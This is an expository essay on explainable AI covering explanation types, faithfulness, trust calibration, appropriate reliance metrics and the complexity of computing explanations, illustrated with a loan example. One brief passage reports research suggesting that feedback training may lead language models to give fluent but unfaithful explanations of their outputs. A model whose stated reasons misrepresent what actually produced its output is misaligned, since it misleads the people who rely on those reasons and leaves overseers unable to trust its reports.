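# The purposes of explainable AI: trust, human-machine teaming and contestability

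## What an explanation of an automated decision is, and who needs one

Explainable AI is a field of research that aims to show people why an automated system produced a particular output. The question is most pressing when the output is a decision about a person, such as whether a bank lends to them or a court grants them bail. Software that makes or recommends such a decision is a *decision system*, and the organisation that uses it and is responsible for the result is the *decision maker*. Many decision systems use machine learning, in which a computer fits a statistical model to past records. No person wrote the rule the model applies, and the engineers who built it may be unable to explain why a particular application was refused.

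In explainable AI, an explanation is information about what led to an output. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes this information from the understanding a person gains from it. The paper also takes up the argument that it makes little sense to call a system interpretable without saying to whom. For example, a list of numerical weights may be all an engineer needs but be useless to a customer.

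### Who asks why

An *operator* receives a system's advice one case at a time and must decide whether to follow it, like a loan officer who can sign or overrule a recommendation to refuse a loan. The operator needs to know whether the advice is good in this case. The system's average record helps, but it isn't enough to decide that. The operator also needs to know what the system leaves out. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin 2018) gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts to score how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. COMPAS doesn't consider how serious the current charge is. Judges are supposed to account for that themselves, but Rudin thinks many may not know this.

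Other operators work beside a system that acts by itself, such as a group of uncrewed aircraft, and often have no single recommendation to accept or reject. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a set of slides on the explainable AI programme of the American military research agency DARPA, Gunning (2017) compares the two kinds of work. An analyst decides which of the items a system has flagged are worth pursuing, while an operator directs autonomous systems through a series of missions and decides which tasks to delegate to them next. The operator needs *situation awareness*. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses Endsley's 1988 definition of the term, which has three levels: perceiving what is going on, understanding what it means, and foreseeing what comes next. Pilots using automated flight controls for the first time similarly wanted to know what the automation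 was doing, why, and what it would do next.

The *affected person*, about whom the decision is made, usually never sees the system. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) rate operators such as doctors and bankers high on knowledge of their field and low on technical knowledge, and they rate patients and customers low on both. Affected people need an explanation they can act on, but the party that has to supply it may have reasons not to. Tomsett and colleagues point out that a lender may fear that applicants will game a system they understand too well. An explanation that exposes a mistake may also cost the lender money.

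Developers also use explanations to find and fix faults in a model. Their needs have shaped the field more than anyone else's. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) links the mismatch between tools and users to researchers who designed explanations around their own intuitions about what makes a good one.

Much of the literature that matches groups of people to kinds of explanation is guesswork. In *Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) instead interviewed 18 professionals who had built or used AI or autonomous systems. The interviewees wanted to know how a system fails and misleads as much as how it works, and some needed to understand it well enough to explain it to somebody else. Only about half said that they always wanted explanations, or needed better ones than they had. Because the interviewees were a small group of well-educated insiders, their answers don't show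 what a refused applicant wants.

### One loan, four explanations

Suppose a lender approves any applicant who meets at least two of three conditions: a sufficient income, no past default, and a long-held job. One applicant has the income, but she once defaulted on a loan and started her job recently. The lender refuses her, and she asks why.

She might get a *feature attribution*, which gives each input a score for its part in the output. A typical one would score her income in favour of approval and the default and the short job equally against it, because the rule treats the three properties alike. She would learn which facts counted and in which direction, but not whether changing just one of the two unfavourable ones would be enough for approval.

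A *counterfactual explanation* would settle that. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, define it as a statement that with certain inputs changed, and all the others left as they were, the system would have returned a different result. Ideally the change is as small as possible. Their own example is an applicant whom a lender refused at an income of £30,000 and would have accepted at £45,000. Two such statements are true of the applicant here: with a long-held job she would have got the loan, and with no past default she would have got it too. Each changes one property, so neither is obviously the smaller change, and a lender that offers only one has made a choice on her behalf. (The choice matters. She can stay in her job, but she can't undo the default.)

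The lender could also give her a *sufficient reason*, a set of input values that fixes the decision whatever the other inputs are. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, require the set to be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it fixes the decision. For this applicant, the sufficient reason is her past default and short job. Given those two facts, the lender refuses her at any income. Neither fact is enough alone, because an applicant with only one of them and a good income gets the loan. A decision can have several sufficient reasons. If an applicant has a good income, a long-held job and no past default, any two of these are a sufficient reason for approval.

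Or the lender could show her a *similar past case*, perhaps an earlier customer with a good income, a default and a new job whom it also refused. That would suggest that the lender treats similar cases alike, though she would have to guess which of the shared facts mattered. Past cases suit the loan officer better. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) proposes that an officer who wants to check a recommendation should look at similar applicants. Their software, described in *AI Explainability 360* (2021), includes a demonstration that shows similar customers and whether they repaid. Repayment is a fact about borrowers, not the model, so these cases can help the officer judge whether the advice is sound as well as where it came from.

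These forms of explanation answer different questions. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 100 user studies, lists "why", "why not", "what if" and "how to" among the usual questions. The sufficient reason answers the applicant's "why", and the counterfactual comes closer to answering "why not" and "how to".

### Black boxes, and explanations made afterwards

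Anyone who has the loan rule can work out all four explanations from it. The rule is an *interpretable model*, simple enough that a person can follow how it reaches its output. A *black-box model* is one whose workings people cannot follow. According to Rudin, this can be because the model is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret. If the lender refused to disclose the loan rule, it would be a black box to the applicant, even if the loan officer could easily follow it.

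Explaining a black-box model requires a separate procedure after the model is built, such as changing the inputs and watching the output, or fitting a simpler model to the black box's answers. The result is called a *post-hoc explanation*. Rudin objects that the simpler model must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original everywhere, nobody would need the original. If the two agree 90% of the time, the explanation model is wrong in one case out of ten, and the person reading it can't tell which cases those are.

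Her remedy is to use interpretable models from the start. She argues that on structured data with meaningful inputs, they usually lose little or no accuracy. She cites a model of three short rules, using only age and number of past crimes, that predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS with its 130 or more factors. Her argument seems right for much of lending and sentencing, but less helpful for a system that reads X-rays or writes prose. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, caution that the label "inherently interpretable" has to be checked. Researchers had applied it to attention mechanisms, the parts of a language model that weight some words over others, but later work cast doubt on whether those weights reflect the model's reasoning.

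### Convincing and false

Jacovi and Goldberg's paper centers on a distinction that recurs throughout explainable AI. A *faithful explanation* reports what determined the output. A *plausible explanation* is one people find convincing, whether or not it is faithful.

Suppose the lender tells the applicant that her income was too low, when in fact no income would have been enough. She would probably believe it, because lenders do care about income and she doesn't know the threshold. She might spend two years working towards a raise, change employers to get it, and be refused again.

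A wrong explanation is harder to catch when it matches most of the decisions. Suppose most of the people the lender has refused are under thirty, and most of those it has approved are older. An analyst who doesn't know the lender's rule fits a simple model to the decisions and gets "refuse anyone under thirty", which reproduces nine decisions in ten. This matches the refusal of our applicant, who is 26, but the rule doesn't use age, so the stated reason is wrong even when the decision matches. Rudin describes the same error with higher stakes. Criminal history and age both correlate with race in American data, so a model that mimics a rearrest score could produce the explanation "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black" for a score that doesn't use race. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS.

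People cannot catch such errors by inspecting the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who could judge whether an explanation matches the model would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. They also show that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. For example, a system could highlight random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and they would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

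A plausible but unfaithful explanation, one that does not match the model's actual reasoning, might be enough for an operator who only wants to sort good advice from bad. It would not be enough for a judge who believes it shows how the model reasoned, and Jacovi and Goldberg say it may be the worst case in that situation. They also doubt that any explanation will ever be perfectly faithful, and would rather measure how faithful an explanation is.

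Language models widen the gap between plausible and faithful explanations, since they can write a fluent reason for anything. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that training on human feedback, which rewards the answers people like, may make explanations less faithful. Researchers still have no settled way to measure faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that they can test it only through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to conclusions that vary by task and model.

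### Trusting, relying, changing, challenging

Trust is an attitude, and *reliance* is the behaviour of acting on a system's output. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) argues for measuring them separately, trust with questionnaires and reliance with something like how far people move their first estimate towards the system's. People's behaviour often doesn't match the trust they report. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of experiments, found this mismatch in multiple studies, and found that most researchers measure only what participants report. So a finding that explanations raise trust is weak evidence that they improve decisions.

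More reliance isn't always better. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) uses the term *appropriate reliance* for accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Suppose a system gets 90 of 100 loan applications right and a loan officer alone would get 80. If she accepts all the system's advice, she gets 90 right and passes on all ten mistakes. To do better than 90, she has to correct more of the system's mistakes than she adds by rejecting good advice. She and the system would then have reached *complementary performance*, which means doing better together than either would alone. *Calibrated trust*, which is trust that matches how reliable the system is on the case at hand, would help her get there.

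The refused applicant faces a different choice. She can accept the refusal as correct and change her circumstances by staying in her job until it counts as long-held, which is called *recourse*. Or she can argue that the refusal is wrong, perhaps because the default on file belongs to someone with the same name, and try to have it reversed. *Contestability* is the possibility of doing so. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) write that someone who seeks recourse grants that she would not have repaid the loan as things stood, whereas someone who contests the refusal holds that she would have.

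Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, add that recourse concerns future decisions and assumes that the person and the decision-maker cooperate, whereas contesting a past decision makes them opponents. Advice on recourse has to concern things a person can change, while a complaint of discrimination usually concerns things she can't easily change, such as race or age. They conclude that no single counterfactual can be expected to serve both recourse and contesting. This bears on the legal debate over a right to an explanation, because some scholars derive that right from the right to contest.

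### What counts as evidence

Proofs can establish what is possible or impossible for every model of a given kind, under exact definitions, but not how people react. Researchers can also test explanation methods without people, for example by deleting the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and checking whether the decision changes.

Experiments with people compare participants who get an explanation with participants who don't, so they can show that the explanation caused a difference, at least for that task and those participants. The participants are usually novices, as in 20 of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Because experiments score people on different scales, reviewers who pool them convert each result into a *standardised effect size* (SMD or Hedges' g), which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread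 (standard deviation) of individual scores. A value of 0.5 means that the averages are half a standard deviation apart.

Legal cases show what a court or regulator could force a decision maker to disclose, and whether the disclosure got a decision overturned, but only in disputes that somebody had the means to pursue. Studies of systems in use give the most direct evidence of whether people read the explanations when money or a patient's health is at stake. These studies can rarely separate the effect of the explanation from everything else that changed when the system was introduced.

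## Theories of how explanations could improve trust and reliance

Engineers and psychologists were studying misplaced trust in machines well before explainable AI became a field. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of that research, describes how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The review also mentions paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost part of the benefit. Because people can trust automation too much, as the crew did, or too little, as the mill operators did, a designer who only tries to raise trust will prevent some failures and cause others. The review's advice is to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust".

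### Trust that fits the system

Lee and See use the word trust only for situations where the outcome is uncertain and a person could lose by depending on somebody or something. Calibrating that trust to a system's average performance is of limited use. Suppose a decision system gives the right advice on 80 of 100 loan applications: 54 of the 60 from salaried applicants, but only 26 of the 40 from the self-employed. A loan officer who expects it to be right 80% of the time for every applicant has the average right, but she trusts it too much with the self-employed (65% right) and too little with the salaried (90%). In Lee and See's terms, her trust lacks *resolution*, because it doesn't change even when the system's capability differs greatly. It also lacks *specificity*, because she trusts the system as a whole, whatever the situation.

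Information about a system's performance, process or purpose could improve a user's trust in it. Performance is the system's track record, process is how it works, including which inputs mattered, and purpose is what its designers built it to do. Lee and See want designers to reveal both past performance and process. They add that the most capable algorithm may be so hard to understand that a simpler, less capable one sometimes works better in practice, because people can tell when to rely on it.

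Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, also consider what caused the trust, and call it *warranted* if the cause was the system's trustworthiness. They propose testing this by measuring people's trust, changing how good the system is, and measuring their trust again. If the officer trusts the system because its screens look professional, her trust won't change when the model gets worse. Her trust is unwarranted even if the system is excellent.

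Jacovi and colleagues hold that a person always trusts a system to do something specific, which they call a contract. The loan officer might trust a system to predict repayment but distrust it to treat men and women alike. For the contract that the system's advice is correct, they imagine a model that answers yes-or-no questions and is right half the time, no better than a coin toss. If an explanation reveals that the model is right much more often on some kinds of case than on others, a user can tell when to follow it, even though its accuracy hasn't changed. They conclude that trusting a model to be correct means having access to the patterns that separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

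### What better reliance would have to look like

A simple example shows how much depends on those patterns. If the system alone gets 80 of 100 cases right, the operator alone gets 70 right, and their errors are independent, then both are right in 56 cases, only the system in 24, only the operator in 14, and neither in 6. When each case has only two possible answers, the operator's choice between her own answer and the system's matters only in the 38 cases where they conflict.

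Suppose she accepts a share *p* of the conflicting advice without being able to tell good advice from bad. On average she gets 56 + 24*p* + 14(1 − *p*) = 70 + 10*p* cases right.

| What the operator does when the advice conflicts with her own answer | Good advice accepted (of 24) | Bad advice accepted (of 14) | Cases right (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Accepts 60% of it | 14.4 | 8.4 | 76 |
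| Accepts 80% of it | 19.2 | 11.2 | 78 |
| Accepts all of it | 24 | 14 | 80 |
| Accepts 80% of the good and 40% of the bad | 19.2 | 5.6 | 83.6 |
| Accepts all of the good and none of the bad | 24 | 0 | 94 |

More trust can raise her from 70 correct cases towards 80, but no further. The operator who reaches 83.6 does better than the system alone, even though she follows it in only 65% of the conflicts. If she accepts 80% of the good advice, she loses 4.8 cases by rejecting the rest, so she has to reject more than a third of the bad advice to beat the system.

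An explanation can only get her past 80 if it makes her treat good and bad advice differently. The assumption of independent errors is also optimistic, because she can correct fewer of the system's mistakes if she finds the same cases hard. If she fails in every case in which the system fails, no way of choosing between the two answers would get her past 80.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

Experimenters don't agree on how to score appropriate reliance. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten take what they call the traditional view and compare only the advice with the final decision. When there are only two possible answers, this comparison only measures whether the final decision was right. An operator who got 70 of 100 cases right without looking at the advice would still score 70 out of 100 for appropriate reliance.

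Another ten studies avoid this by having the operator answer before she sees the advice. They then measure two proportions. *Relative AI reliance* is how often she switches to the advice when her answer was wrong and the advice was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often she keeps her answer when it was right and the advice was wrong. The operator who gets 83.6 scores 0.8 on the first measure and 0.6 on the second, while the one who accepts 80% of the advice, whether right or wrong, scores 0.8 and 0.2. The remaining two studies measure *dominance*, which is how far the system's influence improves or worsens people's decisions.

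All these measures grade reliance by how the case turned out. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that this is a mistake. Suppose two people submit identical loan applications and the system gives the same advice on both, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. Following the advice then counts as appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although nobody could have told them apart beforehand. Fok and Weld would rather grade the decision-maker's strategy, by asking whether she followed whichever was more likely to be right, herself or the system.

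*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) formalizes a similar idea. It defines a person's reliance level as the probability that she follows the system when the two disagree. It then compares her with a hypothetical rational decision maker who sees the case and both answers, and knows how likely each answer is to be right given that information. The *baseline* is the score from always following either the person or the system, whichever scores better overall, which is 80 here. The *benchmark* is the rational decision maker's score. If the case files contain enough information to settle every conflict, the benchmark is 94, so working together can add at most 14 cases. The operator who gets 83.6 has gained 3.6 of them.

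Guo and colleagues divide the other 10.4 into two losses. They ask how well the rational decision maker would do if she had to follow the system exactly as often as the operator does, in 24.8 of the 38 conflicts. She would accept all 24 pieces of good advice and 0.8 of a bad one, and score 93.2. That is 0.8 short of the benchmark. This shortfall is the *reliance loss*, which comes from following the system too often or too seldom. The remaining 9.6 is the *discrimination loss*, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. (They report both as shares of the possible gain, here 6% and 69%.) When they reanalysed an experiment with law-school admission questions, nearly all the loss was discrimination loss. They suggest that designers of explanations should focus less on people's overall level of trust than on helping them pick out the cases where the system is likely to fail.

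The framework also explains a contradiction in the older terms. The operator who accepts 80% of all advice gets 78 of 100 cases right and would do better by accepting more, so she relies on the system too little. Yet 17.2 of her 22 errors come from accepting wrong advice, so by the traditional count her main fault is over-reliance.

But the division into two losses can mislead. She can't tell good advice from bad at all, yet her discrimination loss is also 9.6, the same as for the operator who gets 83.6, because the rational decision maker would get 87.6 at her reliance level. The whole improvement from 78 to 83.6 would therefore count as better-adjusted reliance. Relative self-reliance, which rises from 0.2 to 0.6, describes the change better.

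### Showing the system's reasons

Most explanation methods rest on the idea that a user who sees the system's reasons can compare them with what she knows and notice the bad ones. Jacovi and colleagues call trust gained this way *intrinsic*. The user must understand how the model really reached its answer, and that process must fit her beliefs about how to decide such a case well. The belief can be modest, for example that the number of commas in a text shouldn't matter. Without any such belief, a layperson can follow every step of a small decision tree for an expert task and still not know whether to trust it.

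*Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* (Tomsett, Preece et al., 2020) describes how an explanation could expose a single bad answer. A military analyst uses a model that identifies enemy vehicles in camera images. The explanation for one identification shows that the model focused on the camouflage pattern. She knows that the enemy's patterns don't depend on the type of vehicle, so she doubts this identification. Later, an image shows a new pattern that wasn't in the model's training data. An explanation alone might be meaningless or confusing in this case, but an estimate of how far the image lies from anything the model has learned would warn her. The paper therefore recommends providing both explanations and a measure of uncertainty.

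This account works only if the explanation is faithful, since highlighted camouflage doesn't help the analyst if the model was really using the shape of the turret. Wrong answers must also have visibly bad reasons, and Fok and Weld doubt that they often do. A system can have a credible reason for a wrong answer: the applicant with the past default and the new job might have repaid in full, but the officer will find nothing odd in the reasons for refusing her. When the system gives a bad reason for a correct answer, the officer may reject the answer, and even if she doesn't, she has to work through the case from the beginning and saves no time.

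Guo and colleagues point out that explanations would not change what their rational decision maker does, because she already has the case and the advice, and the explanation adds no information to them. This holds for someone who knows how reliable the system is in every kind of case, but the analyst didn't know that the model relied on camouflage, and learning it was useful to her. Explanations therefore seem to be valuable because people have limited time and knowledge, so a good one has to save the operator work or point out something she would have missed.

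### Making the answer cheap to check

Fok and Weld's own theory is that an explanation helps with a decision to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer, which can take less work than finding it herself. In their main example, a system says that a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, the user has to believe it or solve the maze herself. If the system draws the path, she can follow the line and see in seconds whether it crosses a wall. The large class of problems called NP-complete is similar in that they seem to take very long to solve, but anyone can check a proposed solution quickly.

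Even a system that is usually wrong can be useful if its answers are easy to check. Fok and Weld imagine a system that sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time, but lets users see whether each answer is correct. Someone who would be right 80% of the time without help would accept the system's answer in the 10% of cases where it is correct and do the rest herself, for a total accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%. The explanation also doesn't have to be faithful to how the system reached its answer. If the path it draws through a maze is open, then a path exists, however the system found it.

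Whether people can use an explanation to check a system's answer depends more on the task than on the type of explanation. If a system is asked where Einstein was born and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that names Ulm, the reader can confirm the answer from that sentence. If the system highlights a sentence to show why it judged a film review favourable, the reader can't confirm the judgement from that sentence alone, because the reviewer's verdict may be in a sentence the system didn't highlight. Often an explanation can confirm an answer but can't refute it. If a system says a maze has a way out and draws a path that runs through a wall, the explanation is wrong, but the maze may still have another way out.

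Fok and Weld sorted published experiments by whether the explanations let people check the answer, and found that people and systems together clearly did better than either alone only in experiments where they did. They sorted the experiments after the results were published, so the pattern is less convincing than a successful prediction would be. They also predict that if the task is to say which of three exits is nearest, drawing the shortest path to the recommended exit won't help much, but drawing the shortest paths to all three will.

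If Fok and Weld are right, explanations can do little for many of the decisions that people most want explained. A loan officer can check that the lender's rule leads to a refusal and that the default on file is this applicant's, but not whether the applicant would have repaid, because that depends on events that haven't happened. Fok and Weld accept this, and say that most tasks don't allow easy verification whatever the method of explanation.

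### Offering evidence in place of a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, thinks that the recommendation itself causes much of the trouble. He imagines two friends, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always tells you what the right decision is, even when unsure, and then argues for it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they preferred, three chose Bluster. A show of hands is weak support for Prudence's approach, especially as Miller cites experiments in which people least liked the designs that did most to stop them following bad advice. Those designs used *cognitive forcing*, which makes people think before they see the recommendation, for instance by asking for their own answer first. Miller regards this as Bluster's approach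 with the recommendation delayed.

He argues that existing decision systems behave like Bluster, giving an answer and then reasons why it is right and the alternatives are wrong. If the operator disagrees, the systems have little else to offer her. He proposes *evaluative AI*, which gives evidence for and against whichever options she wants to consider and doesn't necessarily recommend any. In his example, a doctor must diagnose a patient's skin lesion as one of seven conditions. The tool highlights the three most likely. If the doctor asks about basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the tool lists the location on the back, the colour, the scarring and the occasional bleeding as evidence for it, and the asymmetric shape, the itching and a recent change of colour as evidence against it. This evidence concerns the patient's symptoms, which the doctor has to explain, whereas an ordinary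 explanation accounts for the system's diagnosis.

Miller bases the design on research into how experts decide. In one study of trainee anaesthetists, those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind did little better. The best trainees reached a conclusion quickly and then looked for evidence against it. People who decide this way have nothing to test a recommendation with if it comes only with a justification.

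In the loan example, the officer would see the applicant's income as evidence for approval, and the default and short time in the job as evidence against. A feature attribution shown without the recommendation would look much the same, but it describes the lender's rule. The evidence should instead be about repayment, such as how often borrowers with one old default pay back a loan. If the tool only repeats what the rule takes into account, the officer learns how the lender decides but little about whether the applicant is likely to repay.

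Miller intends the approach for fairly high-stakes decisions that are infrequent enough for people to have time to explore. He concedes that it probably won't reduce mental effort, and that people who ignore recommendations may ignore evidence too. An early test, *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024), found more accurate decisions and less reliance than with recommendations, though under-reliance rose slightly. The narrowing of options deserves more suspicion than Miller gives it. A tool that highlights three of seven conditions has already made a recommendation of sorts, and if it wrongly leaves out melanoma, the doctor may never ask for the evidence on it.

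### Whether tested accuracy is enough

A different view, strongest in medicine, is that operators should trust a system because it has passed good tests, whether or not anyone can explain its answers. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that today's explanation methods are unlikely to produce trust, transparency or less bias in decisions about individual patients.

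Medical history has good examples for this side. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before they understood how it worked, and how lithium steadies mood is still uncertain. A persuasive theory led surgeons to harm women with breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, until clinical trials showed that the theory was wrong. If a hospital chooses a less accurate model because its doctors can understand it, some patients will get a wrong diagnosis that the more accurate model would have avoided.

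Jacovi and colleagues call this kind of trust *extrinsic*. It is based on how a system behaves in tests, and it is warranted if the system is trustworthy and the test cases resemble the cases it will handle in use. Similarly, a patient may trust a doctor because of the doctor's long history of correct diagnoses.

The weakness of the argument is that an operator can't tell from average accuracy whether the case in front of her is an exception. In the 100 cases above, the system was right in 80 and she was right in 70. Based on those averages, she should accept all the advice, which gets her 80 right and no more. That is a good policy if she would otherwise accept only 60% of it. But the averages give her no way to catch any of the system's 20 mistakes, and it is hard to see why an operator is needed if not to catch them.

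A defender of testing can reply that the tests should be more detailed, which seems right. A simple table could show the loan officer that her system is correct for only 65% of self-employed applicants, and it would probably help her more than most feature attributions. But such a table only covers exceptions that somebody thought to test for. If nobody tested the analyst's vehicle model for camouflage, she could learn of the problem only from the explanation.

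Ghassemi and colleagues call current methods a *false hope* in their paper's title, but other writers on medicine are more hopeful about them. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that an explanation that only approximates the model can still improve clinicians' working understanding of it and make the decisions they reach with it more accurate. Ghassemi still sees a use for explanations. *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's article about a talk she gave, recommends them for auditing and monitoring systems to catch flaws and biases. An auditor can compare explanations across thousands of cases and investigate the strange ones, which a doctor with one patient and one explanation cannot do.

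## Proofs that explaining can be harder than deciding

An operator who checks a system's reasons against her own knowledge needs those reasons to be faithful, and for some models a faithful explanation takes far more computation than the decision. A computer decides a case by running the model once. An explanation such as "with this default and this short time in the job, the lender refuses at any income" is also a claim about other applicants, so the lender may have to run the model on a great many of them to guarantee that the claim is true.

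### The loan rule, case by case

Each of the loan rule's three conditions either holds or doesn't, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of applicant, and the lender approves the four that meet at least two conditions. Each row below fixes some of the refused applicant's three facts and shows how many of the matching kinds of applicant the lender approves.

| Facts kept fixed | Matching kinds | Approved | Share approved |
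|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 4 | 1/2 |
| Income | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Default | 4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Short job | 4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Income and default | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Income and short job | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Default and short job | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All three | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The row for the default and the short job confirms that these two facts are her smallest sufficient reason, because no applicant who shares both is approved. Each of the two rows above it has one approved applicant, who provides one of her two counterfactuals.

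The same shares produce the *Shapley value*, a feature attribution from game theory. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) analyse SHAP, a popular version of it, in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*. If an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, the share approved is the average output. Before anyone knows anything about the applicant, this average is 1/2. As her facts are revealed one at a time, each fact's effect is the change it makes to the average. That effect depends on which facts came before, so a fact's Shapley value is its average effect over all possible orders.

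| Order in which the facts come out | Income | Default | Short job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, default, job | +1/4 | −1/4 | −1/2 |
| Income, job, default | +1/4 | −1/2 | −1/4 |
| Default, income, job | +1/4 | −1/4 | −1/2 |
| Default, job, income | 0 | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| Job, income, default | +1/4 | −1/2 | −1/4 |
| Job, default, income | 0 | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | +1/6 | −1/3 | −1/3 |

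The three scores add up to −1/2, her output (0) minus the average output (1/2). They always add up to this difference, because every order starts at the average and ends at her decision. The figures assume that the conditions are independent and that each holds for half of all applicants. A different mix of applicants would change the scores even under the same rule.

With 30 yes-or-no inputs there are 1,073,741,824 kinds of applicant, and the same number of possible sets of facts to keep fixed. A computer that takes a thousandth of a second per decision would need 12 days to go through every kind of applicant once. With 60 inputs it would need about 37 million years, even if each decision took no longer than before.

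If a model's rule is simple enough, its decisions can be explained without checking every combination of conditions. Suppose the lender has 30 conditions and approves anyone who meets at least 15. An applicant who meets 12 would get the loan by meeting any three more. Any 16 of the 18 conditions she fails are a sufficient reason for the denial, because someone who fails 16 can meet at most 14. Working this out requires no runs of the model, though a reason with 16 parts may not be much use to her. The amount of computation an explanation takes therefore depends on whether the model allows such shortcuts.

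### What "hard" means

Computer scientists call a method *polynomial-time*, or loosely "fast", if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as the cube. Doubling the number of inputs makes a cubic method take eight times as long, but it squares the number of combinations for a method that tries every one.

The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that have a fast method. The class NP contains those where every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check fast. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some combination of true and false values for a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. Such a combination is easy to check but may be very hard to find. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and *NP-complete* if it is also in NP. Most researchers believe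 that no NP-hard problem has a fast method (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it. *#P-hard* is the counterpart for counting problems. A fast method for a #P-hard problem would let us quickly count the combinations that make a formula true, and so also tell whether there are any.

Neural networks face this difficulty because they can compute logical formulas, as *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) shows. If true is 1 and false is 0, a unit that outputs 1 − *x* reverses its input. A unit that outputs *x* + *y* − 1, or 0 if that is negative, gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. Units like these can be combined to reproduce any formula. Suppose a lender's network computes a formula and refuses every applicant for whom the formula is false. A counterfactual for a refused applicant is then a combination of inputs that makes the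 formula true. A fast method that found a counterfactual in any network, or established that there was none, would therefore solve satisfiability.

### Which models are easy to explain

Barceló and colleagues compare three types of model with yes-or-no inputs. A *perceptron* gives each input a weight, adds up the weights of the inputs that are "yes", and approves if the total reaches a threshold. The loan rule is a perceptron with three weights of 1 and a threshold of 2.

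| Question about one decision | Decision tree | Perceptron | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that reverses it? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Do these facts fix it? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of facts that fixes it? | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With these facts fixed, how many kinds of applicant get approval? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

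For a perceptron, the computer ranks the facts about the applicant by how strongly each weighs towards the decision. Changing the facts in that order until the decision flips gives the smallest change, and fixing them in that order until the decision is guaranteed gives the smallest sufficient reason.

The two kinds of explanation in the neural network's column differ in how hard they are to check. A counterfactual is hard to find but easy to check, since the lender only has to run the network again on the changed application. Checking a sufficient reason means ruling out approval for every combination of the remaining inputs. That is *coNP-complete*, as hard as proving that a formula can never be true. *Σ₂ᵖ-complete* problems are probably harder still, because the search for a solution includes checks of this kind. With one run of the network, the lender can therefore always show that a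 long-held job would have got the applicant the loan, but proving that no income would have done so may take too much computation to be practical.

Some explanations are hard to compute even for decision trees, the textbook example of an interpretable model. Finding the smallest sufficient reason for a tree's decision is NP-complete. *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (2025) adds that it is #P-complete to count the sufficient reasons that include a given fact, which would be a natural way to rank facts by importance. Neither result matters for a tree with five branches, but a tree with thousands can be hard to explain even though it is easy to run.

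The difficulty of computing Shapley values depends on how the inputs are distributed as well as on the type of model. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that when the inputs are independent, computing Shapley values is exactly as hard as computing the model's average output. That is fast for linear regression, decision trees and forests that average the outputs of their trees. It is #P-hard for common neural networks and for logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability and is among the simplest and most widely used models. When the inputs depend on each other, as income and job history do, Shapley values can be hard to compute even for a model that just repeats one of its inputs. They are also #P-hard to compute if the averages come from a table of past records. TreeSHAP, a well-known fast algorithm for decision trees, therefore cannot always compute such values exactly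 unless P = NP.

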